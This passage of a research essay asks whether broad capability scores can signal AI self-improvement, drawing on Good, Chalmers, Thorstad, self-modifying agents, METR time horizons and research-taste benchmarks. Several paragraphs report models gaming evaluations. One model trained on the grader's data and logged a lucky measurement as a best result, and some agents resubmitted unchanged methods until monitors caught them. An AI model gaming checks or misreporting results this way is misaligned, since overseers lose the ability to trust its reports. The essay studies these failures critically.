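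A threshold on the rate of progress needs an interval scale, on which a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere. It compares the pace in two periods, as Anthropic does with its own version of the index, and those periods cover different parts of the scale. The zero point and the size of the unit don't affect the comparison. For example, multiplying every ECI score by ten would leave the ratio of 14 to 6 points a year unchanged. But if a point at 160 represents less real progress than a point at 130, the ratio is wrong. Estimates of how much research each further point takes have the same weakness.

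The best defence of rate thresholds is that a sudden acceleration survives a change of scale. If g is a smooth function, the pace on the new scale is

g′(C) × dC/dt

Here dC/dt is the pace on the old scale, and g′(C) is how much the new scale stretches the old one at capability C. C is nearly the same just before and just after a sudden change in pace, so g′(C) is too. If the pace suddenly quadruples on the index, it therefore also quadruples on the time-horizon scale. A gradual speed-up over several years may differ in size between the two scales, because g′(C) may change as capability rises.

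A scale that stretches abruptly at one score could still produce a false break. But the stretch would affect every company whose models reached that score, whenever they reached it, while a real acceleration begins at a particular time. The French company Mistral provides a rough check because its models trail the leaders. In Epoch AI's data, its best score rose by about 16 points in the ten months to July 2024, reaching 127.5, and then took 21 months to rise by another 15. The leading models improved faster after passing about the same score, so a stretched scale should have made Mistral appear to improve faster there too. This is weak evidence, because Mistral's early gains came partly from moving to much larger models.

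Looking only at short periods before and after a change leaves fewer models to compare, so chance matters more. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of pace within two or three months if it affected all models, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Using real data, they estimated the 2024 speed-up at 1.95 times, or about 1.7 times when they added the sparse data from before 2023.

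A rate threshold would be safer if it required the same sudden change on several measures built from different kinds of test. Even then, with so many false alarms, crossing the threshold would be a better reason to investigate than to impose precautions automatically.

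## Whether self-improvement requires broad ability

Even a perfect measure of breadth would be useless for a self-improvement threshold if breadth and self-improvement were unrelated. A low score can rule out the danger only if self-improvement requires breadth, which is the weaker version of the second premise. Writers' arguments on the subject would hold for a much less capable machine, but they have usually imagined one that beats people at everything, which can make the premise seem obvious.

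### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, as each machine designed a better one.

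Breadth appears only in the argument's definition. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines but was hopeless at law and chemistry would start the same process. The argument therefore supports the claim that a broad enough machine could improve itself, but it doesn't show that a narrower one couldn't.

Good hints at such a reason elsewhere in the paper, where he claims that the designer of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. If so, a machine that knew only engineering would not know enough to design one. Similarly, in an earlier sketch by Good (1962), people would build a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, give it a general education, teach it how it works and then ask it to design a larger one.

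### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divides Good's argument into premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
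2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. Both routes would probably lead to a system with the full range of human abilities, but that breadth would come from the method used to build the system. Chalmers also allows for machine learning, which can produce a system with much more uneven abilities.

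Whether the second premise holds depends on the method used to build AI. Simulating a brain might not lead to anything more intelligent than a human, because making the simulation more accurate only brings it closer to a human brain. Machine learning is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

The third premise rests on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, which builds one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. The 49th system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

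A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that shows how the thesis could fail. A "superteacher" would be better than anyone at teaching, including teaching teachers, and so could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". In a later reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers responds that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, because human brains have limited capacity. AI design may not have this limit, but somebody has to show that.

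### The link between design and other abilities

Chalmers accepts that intelligence may not be a single measurable thing, and gives another version of the argument that does without it. This version needs a capacity G that amplifies itself. Let G(x) be how much of the capacity system x has, and let G′(x) be the most that any system built by x could have. G amplifies itself if people can build a system with more of it than they have, and if, for any two later systems a and b where a has more of it,

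G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

The argument also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and that reaches any given level once G is high enough, so that an explosion in G leads to an explosion in H.

One of Chalmers's suggestions for G is programming ability. If a system could program better than people do, it could write a better programmer, which could write a better one still. In this version, breadth comes last, as other abilities rise along with programming. A breadth score might therefore stay low even after self-improvement had begun.

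The other abilities may also fail to improve. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and leaves open how closely different abilities correlate in artificial systems. Strong correlations between benchmark scores suggest a fairly close link in today's models, but companies trained those models to be good at many things. A system that changed itself only to become a better programmer could have a different mix of abilities.

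Chalmers notes that the process could in principle start with a system far below human level overall, if it could improve itself. But he doubts that such systems are easy to find, since people are the clearest example of a system that can build more intelligent ones.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. This is a stronger form of Good's remark about the brain. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could produce such a system by a route quite unlike human intelligence. The development of language models supports his reply, because their developers never had a complete theory of human thought.

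### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs far stronger evidence than anyone has offered.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, progress in computer chips kept pace only because companies put in vastly more money and labour, while research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.
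- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms.
- Performance grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

The last objection depends heavily on the scale. Elo ratings, which measure strength in chess and Go, are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds.

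Most of these objections apply equally to broad and narrow systems. They also concern growth by several orders of magnitude, whereas a developer may want to take precautions when AI only doubles the pace of progress. Measuring breadth alone cannot show whether research output can grow faster than ideas get harder to find, because that depends on the strength of the feedback.

Thorstad criticizes the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers supports by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. In Chalmers's example, a small difference in design ability meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than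 he was but much worse at designing machines.

This last point counts against both Chalmers and the weaker premise. If people can be highly intelligent without being good designers, the two abilities are at least partly separate, and a machine might be a good designer without being generally intelligent.

Chalmers can answer by restricting the argument to design ability, as the version with G does. Thorstad anticipates this reply and objects that Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all, and that Turing's own lead over an average person was not small. The first objection has less force now that AI systems write most of the code at leading laboratories. The second still stands, so the Turing example does little to show that small improvements in a designer lead to large improvements in what it designs.

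### The weakest link in a research project

The best argument that self-improvement requires breadth comes from Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, which he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can run faster but the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. AI research is a chain of different tasks, so the tasks that can't be sped up limit its overall speed in the same way.

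Suppose that a research project has five stages, and that it fails if any one of them fails. A specialist system is excellent at four stages but poor at choosing ideas, while an all-rounder is fairly good at everything:

| Chance of success | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | 10% | 75% |
| Designing the experiment | 95% | 75% |
| Writing the code | 95% | 75% |
| Running the experiment | 95% | 75% |
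| Analysing the results | 95% | 75% |
| **Whole project, system working alone** | 8% | 24% |
| **Whole project, with a person choosing the idea** | 77% | 30% |

Working alone, the all-rounder completes three times as many projects as the specialist, despite having a lower average. Making the specialist perfect at its four best stages would raise its success rate only to 10%.

If a person who succeeds 95% of the time chooses the ideas, the specialist completes more than twice as many projects as the all-rounder, because its own inability to choose ideas matters far less.

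People still limit the speed. Say the project takes people 100 working days, ten of which go on choosing the idea. If the specialist does the other 90 days' work 20 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, which is about seven times faster than before. However fast the system becomes, the project will always take at least ten days, so the speed-up can never exceed ten times. If f is the share of the original work that people still have to do at their old speed, the limit is

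maximum speed-up = 1 / f

A system that automates three-quarters of research work can make it at most four times as fast, and one that automates half can at most double its speed. A fairly narrow system could therefore double the speed of research if it were fast enough and its abilities covered half of the work.

Some bottlenecks do not depend on ability, so they would hold back the broadest system as much as the specialist. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts computing power among the strongest objections to rapid self-improvement through software, because progress requires large experiments. If running the experiment takes 20 of the 100 days and better software cannot shorten it, the maximum speedup in the example falls from ten times to about three.

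A system can also compensate for a weak stage by trying many times. Working alone, the specialist completes 8% of its projects, but in 30 independent attempts it has about a 92% chance of completing at least one. This is wasteful, and it works only if something can reliably identify the successful attempt. A quick automatic test may be able to identify a faster program, but it is much harder to identify a good research direction, whose value might become clear only after months of work.

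### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent systems that improve themselves or their tools rely on exactly this combination of many attempts and automatic tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe one that rewrites its own code. It began as a simple coding agent, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did its thinking. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

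1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the agent read the records of its own test results, propose an improvement and add it to its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and giving more to the ones that do well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools, and learned to try a task several times and have a model pick the best answer.

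Two comparisons help explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could not use their improvements to make further improvements, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only its latest version, and a bad change made later progress harder. With the full archive, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

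The gains carried over to other programming work, though unevenly. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, so it made less than a sixth of the SWE-bench agent's improvement there. The gains also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the original agent scored 19%.

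Zhang and colleagues assume that success on programming benchmarks reflects the ability to self-improve, since changing an agent's code is a programming task. Chalmers similarly suggests that G could be programming ability. Their first comparison gives the assumption some support, because agents that programmed better were also better at improving agents.

However, the system could not retrain the language model, choose its own benchmarks or change the rules for running the archive. It could only get more out of the same model. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains. The run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

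### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on other programs rather than its own code. It keeps a population of candidate programs for a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model changes some of the better ones and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The next round starts from the best programs.

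AlphaEvolve can still contribute to its own improvement, because some of those programs help to train Gemini, the family of models that powers it. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important part of Gemini's code run 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. This illustrates the bottleneck argument, since that part of the code must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%. If each round of improvement cut training time by 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve it.

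AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. According to daily.dev, by 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve routinely on its own infrastructure, and it had improved the circuits of the next generation of AI chips and made software take up 9% less storage space. AlphaEvolve made these useful gains in several parts of AI development without having to do the work of a whole research team.

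People did the rest of that work by describing the problem, writing a first program and supplying the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. The experts had to work out what to aim for because AlphaEvolve could not.

### Newer systems and the models inside them

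Later systems have loosened some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how its whole line of descendants performs. There would be little reason to do this if an agent's own score predicted its descendants' performance well, so the change casts some doubt on the assumption that better programmers are always better self-improvers. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, builds and revises its own tools while working on a software problem.

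Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this improved its performance in more than one domain. That is a step towards open-ended self-improvement and weakens the idea that such systems can improve only at programming, though the system is still far from being able to do AI research on its own.

These systems are only limited evidence that self-improvement doesn't require breadth. Their tasks are narrow, but the language models inside them learned from text on almost every subject, and that general knowledge may have helped the agents interpret bug reports or think of better tools. To test this, researchers could run the same procedure with a model trained almost entirely on code. If it improved itself just as much, that would show that this kind of self-improvement doesn't need breadth.

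### Anthropic's two routes to acceleration

Anthropic has to judge how broad a model's abilities are when it decides whether the model crosses its threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview concluded in April that the model met neither condition.

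The model's test results could have suggested otherwise. On one task, it sped up a program 399-fold, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of skilled human work. The model did so well on Anthropic's automated research tasks that the company could no longer use them to rule out a dangerous level of ability.

In a survey of 18 staff who used the model every day, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the tools around it. The weaknesses they reported included managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the company's priorities, judging what was worth doing and checking its own work.

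Poor checking can undermine repeated attempts. After optimising a program, for example, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result. In another test, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on that data. A system that improves itself by keeping whatever scores highest could build on errors like these for many rounds, unless the evaluator caught them.

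In section 2.3.5 of the system card, Anthropic considers whether a model could dramatically speed up progress without being able to replace most of its researchers. The company thinks this is unlikely by default, because so many talented people and so much computing power already go into improving models. It expects dramatic acceleration to require one of two things:

- "very broad capabilities", to the point where the model could replace at least many senior researchers and engineers; or
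- "extreme and consistently impactful specialized capabilities" in core areas of AI research.

The bottleneck argument supports the first half of this view. A narrow ability that speeds up a tenth of the work can raise total output by at most 11%. Anthropic also expects that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling staff or individual productivity, because research has diminishing returns. To double the pace, a specialist system would therefore have to speed up well over half of the work, or make discoveries that no amount of ordinary effort would have produced.

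In the second half, Anthropic admits that breadth is not strictly necessary. It adds that extreme specialised ability would be obvious to its staff, who would then study it further. That may well be true inside a company that uses its models all day, but it relies on qualitative judgment, as does the main finding that the model could not replace senior researchers. An outside regulator who saw only a breadth score could not detect a model capable of self-improvement through specialised ability.

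### Which kinds of self-improvement need breadth

A system that rewrites its own harness must be good at programming and have a reliable test of whether each change helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own harness in 2025 using a model that is now far behind the best. This kind of self-improvement does not require broad ability, except perhaps the general knowledge a language model needs to program well.

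When people still take part in AI research, AI systems need only be competent at a large enough share of the work. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research, yet METR estimated that the pace of the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. If AI accounts for much of that increase, a laboratory can speed up substantially while people still do the parts that AI does badly.

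Breadth matters most when AI improves itself without people. A system working alone has to handle every stage of the research, or make up for the stages it does badly with trial and error that takes few resources. Breadth still matters when people are involved, because the share of the work left to them limits the speed-up unless the laboratory hires more of them or finds methods that need less of their work. To keep speeding up its own development beyond that limit, AI has to take over the remaining work, which means doing more kinds of tasks.

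Self-improvement requires ability across the tasks of AI research, such as choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. A system could do all of these without being able to follow a piece of music or negotiate a contract. A test meant to rule out self-improvement should leave out abilities like those, because a system that scores zero on one of them may still be able to do research.

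The weaker premise therefore holds for self-improvement without human help, as long as the test covers the right tasks and includes the tools and other models that the system would use. It fails when a model speeds up research inside a laboratory, because the researchers can supply the abilities it lacks. Such a model could double the output of a thousand researchers and still get an accurate low score on the test.

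## How well broad scores predict ability at AI research

An employer can check an aptitude test by hiring people with a range of scores and seeing whether the high scorers do better work a year later. If they do, the test has predictive validity. In psychology, the criterion is the work that a test is meant to predict. For a breadth threshold, the criterion is how much a model can contribute to AI research.

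It is hard to check how well breadth scores predict research ability in AI models, partly because few models have done enough research to judge. Suppose a tester found a correlation of 0.6 between breadth scores and research output across ten such models. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be anything from nonexistent to very strong.

Breadth and research output also both rise with each generation of models, and as with benchmark scores, this alone would make them correlate. A partial correlation removes what two quantities share with a third. If x is breadth, y is research output and t is release date, it is

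r(xy·t) = (r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

If breadth and research output have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with release date, their partial correlation controlling for release date is only 0.21. A regulator comparing two models released in the same month should rely on this lower figure. The 0.85 correlation helps somewhat in predicting the research output of next year's models, but only if the trend continues, and release date would predict it almost as well.

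Noise in experts' ratings of research can also obscure a real relationship between breadth and research ability. If only a quarter of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in research quality, the measured correlation with breadth will be half the true one. A weak correlation would therefore not prove that breadth is irrelevant.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Zhu gets around the shortage of research data by making a more modest prediction, of a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on eleven others. Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work. They are GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) and two tests of agents that use tools while talking to someone. Before looking at the results, Zhu fixed four hypotheses and a pass mark for each:

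| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| The factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and adjusting for date cuts its share by at least 15 points | 50.5%, and 14.9 points | First part supported, second part failed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after adjustment for date | It keeps only one factor, shared by all twelve benchmarks | Failed |
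| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The interval for the improvement excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Improvement of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), with clear gains on three of four | Supported, with linear methods |

The date adjustment missed its threshold by 0.1 points, and Zhu reported this as a failure rather than changing the threshold. The adjustment would have passed easily, at 24.1 points, if the analysis had used one configuration per model, so the result is weak evidence either way.

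The last two results seem to conflict, since economic benchmarks do not form a separate group, yet a single index leaves out information that helps predict them. To test prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark, estimated the factors from the other eleven using four-fifths of the models, and predicted the hidden scores of the remaining fifth. Release date and model size alone accounted for 46% of the variation in hidden scores. A plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%, and three factors accounted for 81%.

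The gain from 77% to 81% is real but small. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 points to 6.5. The gain was at least as large on the eight benchmarks unrelated to paid work, but it reversed when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. Zhu explains the conflict by saying that the test for a second factor is stricter. The factor has to stand out from random data, which is difficult with 96 configurations, while a prediction only has to improve slightly and consistently.

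Zhu recommends that anyone who builds a new benchmark run both tests on it. A benchmark that fails both only remeasures general progress, so the two tests would make a good entry requirement for a breadth battery.

The 77% is encouraging for the second premise, but it comes from an easy test. The average that predicted each economic benchmark included the other three, and Zhu says leaving out all four at once would have been a sharper test. One company also ran all twelve benchmarks in the same way. Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict professional work outside the leaderboard.

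### Time horizons

A tester who doubts that a broad score says much about research could measure something closer to it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) starts from the observation that AI agents often have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together. If so, the length of the tasks a model can finish may say more about its usefulness than the number of subjects it knows. METR calculates a model's time horizon as follows:

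1. People with the right expertise attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has succeeded, it estimates a time.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is how long a task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon, the curve is

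P(success) = σ(β (log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the same curve Epoch AI uses for its index, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours and a slope, β, of 0.6 should complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 77% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks of up to about 3.2 hours, a fifth of its time horizon.

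Time horizons have grown very fast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

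The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human completion times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But METR's testers could easily be faster or slower than typical experts. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. At the current pace, the date when a model crosses a given threshold would then be uncertain by about four months in either direction.

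The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

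### Why METR is running out of tasks

To measure a long horizon, METR needs tasks that the best models fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its set in January from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The margins were still wide with the larger set. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older tasks.

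Models caught up within weeks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time in February, and four of them reliably. The fewer tasks a model fails, the more its estimated time horizon depends on statistical assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical modelling cut recent models' estimates by up to 20% and changed older models' estimates less.

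METR could write longer tasks, but *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that as tasks get longer, they become exponentially more difficult to write and their results become less valid. Most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not self-contained. They involve asking colleagues what they want, waiting for results and changing the plan, so a task that leaves these out doesn't resemble the job much. METR also has limited staff, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it may measure some models late or skip them altogether, which would be a problem for a law that relied on its figures.

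*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's response, published on November 20. It uses both time horizons and a second measure, the MCI, which has its own modelling method. The MCI is a good check on time horizons if it rests on different tasks or assumptions, but if both came from the same results, they would share the same gaps.

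The update's new tasks may matter more than its new measure. Some are much longer than before, and others are open-ended and require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models that can finish a week of programming designed new AI evaluations, a job METR's staff do routinely, but METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

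This unevenness may come from training. A developer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, wherever a computer can check the answer. Checking whether a research direction was good takes much longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. If it doesn't, a capability index made mostly of checkable tests will increasingly overestimate how good models are at the rest of research.

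### High scores and work inside the laboratories

OpenAI's internal data allow a direct comparison between scores and research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published success rates two months later. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Agents that can complete some tasks lasting days evidently still fail more than half of those lasting two to four hours.

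*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons and compares them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At 80% success, the horizons predicted from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on September 1, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

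Part of this gap probably comes from using an 80% success rate. Some real requests are impossible, because the idea does not work or the instructions make no sense, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Suppose that 15% of requests at every length are impossible. A model then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. For the model above with a 16-hour horizon, this cuts the 80% horizon from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes, a fivefold drop with no change in ability. The 50% horizon falls only to about 11 hours. Impossible requests at that rate would still leave a six- or sevenfold gap at OpenAI.

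The comparison is strong evidence against using a benchmark horizon to forecast unsupervised research. It is weaker evidence against using the index to rank models, since a constant 33-fold error would not change their order. But the error is not constant. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the index-based forecasts predicted.

Anthropic had already seen a gap between scores and research ability in April, when Claude Mythos Preview passed nearly all of the company's automated research tasks. The tasks had worked for identifying models below the threshold, because those models failed them, but passing them does not show whether a model has reached it.

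Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence, including the survey of 18 staff, to argue that the model could not replace its researchers. Five of the 18 thought the model could already do an entry-level researcher's job or had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools, so the staff did not agree that this point was far away. The survey was also very small. If a fifth of all staff had believed the model could already do the job, a random sample of 18 would still have included at most one person who believed this about 10% of the time.

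Still, each automated task came with a goal and a scoring program, so the tasks barely tested the weaknesses that staff had reported, such as poor judgment of what was worth doing. Anthropic now also tests the pace of its progress with its own capability index, but that index misses whatever its benchmarks don't measure.

### Choosing between research proposals

"Research taste" is researchers' term for the judgment behind decisions with no obvious right answer. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to tackle it. Taste matters for self-improvement because experiments use scarce computing power. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and 10 of them are informative, a model that chooses well enough to make 20 informative has the same effect as doubling the laboratory's computing power.

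*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

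The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable's result is only just outside that range. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one did as well as Fable. But there is some evidence that Fable was not guessing. When it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it rated one proposal at a time.

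Claude Opus 5 was among the models that did no better than chance. It came out a month after Fable 5 and scores within a point of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a regulator who used the index to predict research judgment would have expected Opus to do about as well as Fable. However, 92 pairs are too few to show that Opus's judgment is worse than Fable's.

Some of the failures have little to do with taste. Models changed their answers depending on which proposal came first, and their stated probabilities shifted by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. A laboratory could fix problems like these fairly quickly, so a low score on TASTE might not rule out good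 judgment for long.

The human judgments used as the standard are also unreliable. Before discussion, and with less confident judgments included, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. When they disagreed, they had often misread a proposal or had different expectations about whether a technique would work. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objects that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable had few tokens and no web search. When a model disagrees with the researchers, the model could be right, but *TASTE* cannot show this because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposal was better.

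### Research with a measurable goal

Agents do far better at research when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The agent could then see every agent's scores and try again.

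The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so raising a benchmark from 60% to 80% scored one half. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

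Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not help, even though they were free to develop it.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had random noise of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The hidden benchmark and a separate audit show that the improvements were real, but the measured margin over the researchers is probably too large.

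The study also explains how agents can succeed at research even though models do so badly on TASTE. An agent that can test an idea in half an hour does not need to know in advance whether the idea is good. If each test took a month, 150 tests would take more than twelve years, so the agent would need to be good at choosing which ideas to test.

People also used their own judgment in the setup when they picked the faults, checked the benchmarks, and required methods to improve several benchmarks at once. The last requirement mattered because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to others. Of 1,601 recorded runs, 2.4% involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Monitors caught these, but an agent working alone would have to keep itself from cheating.

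### Tests that a research battery would need

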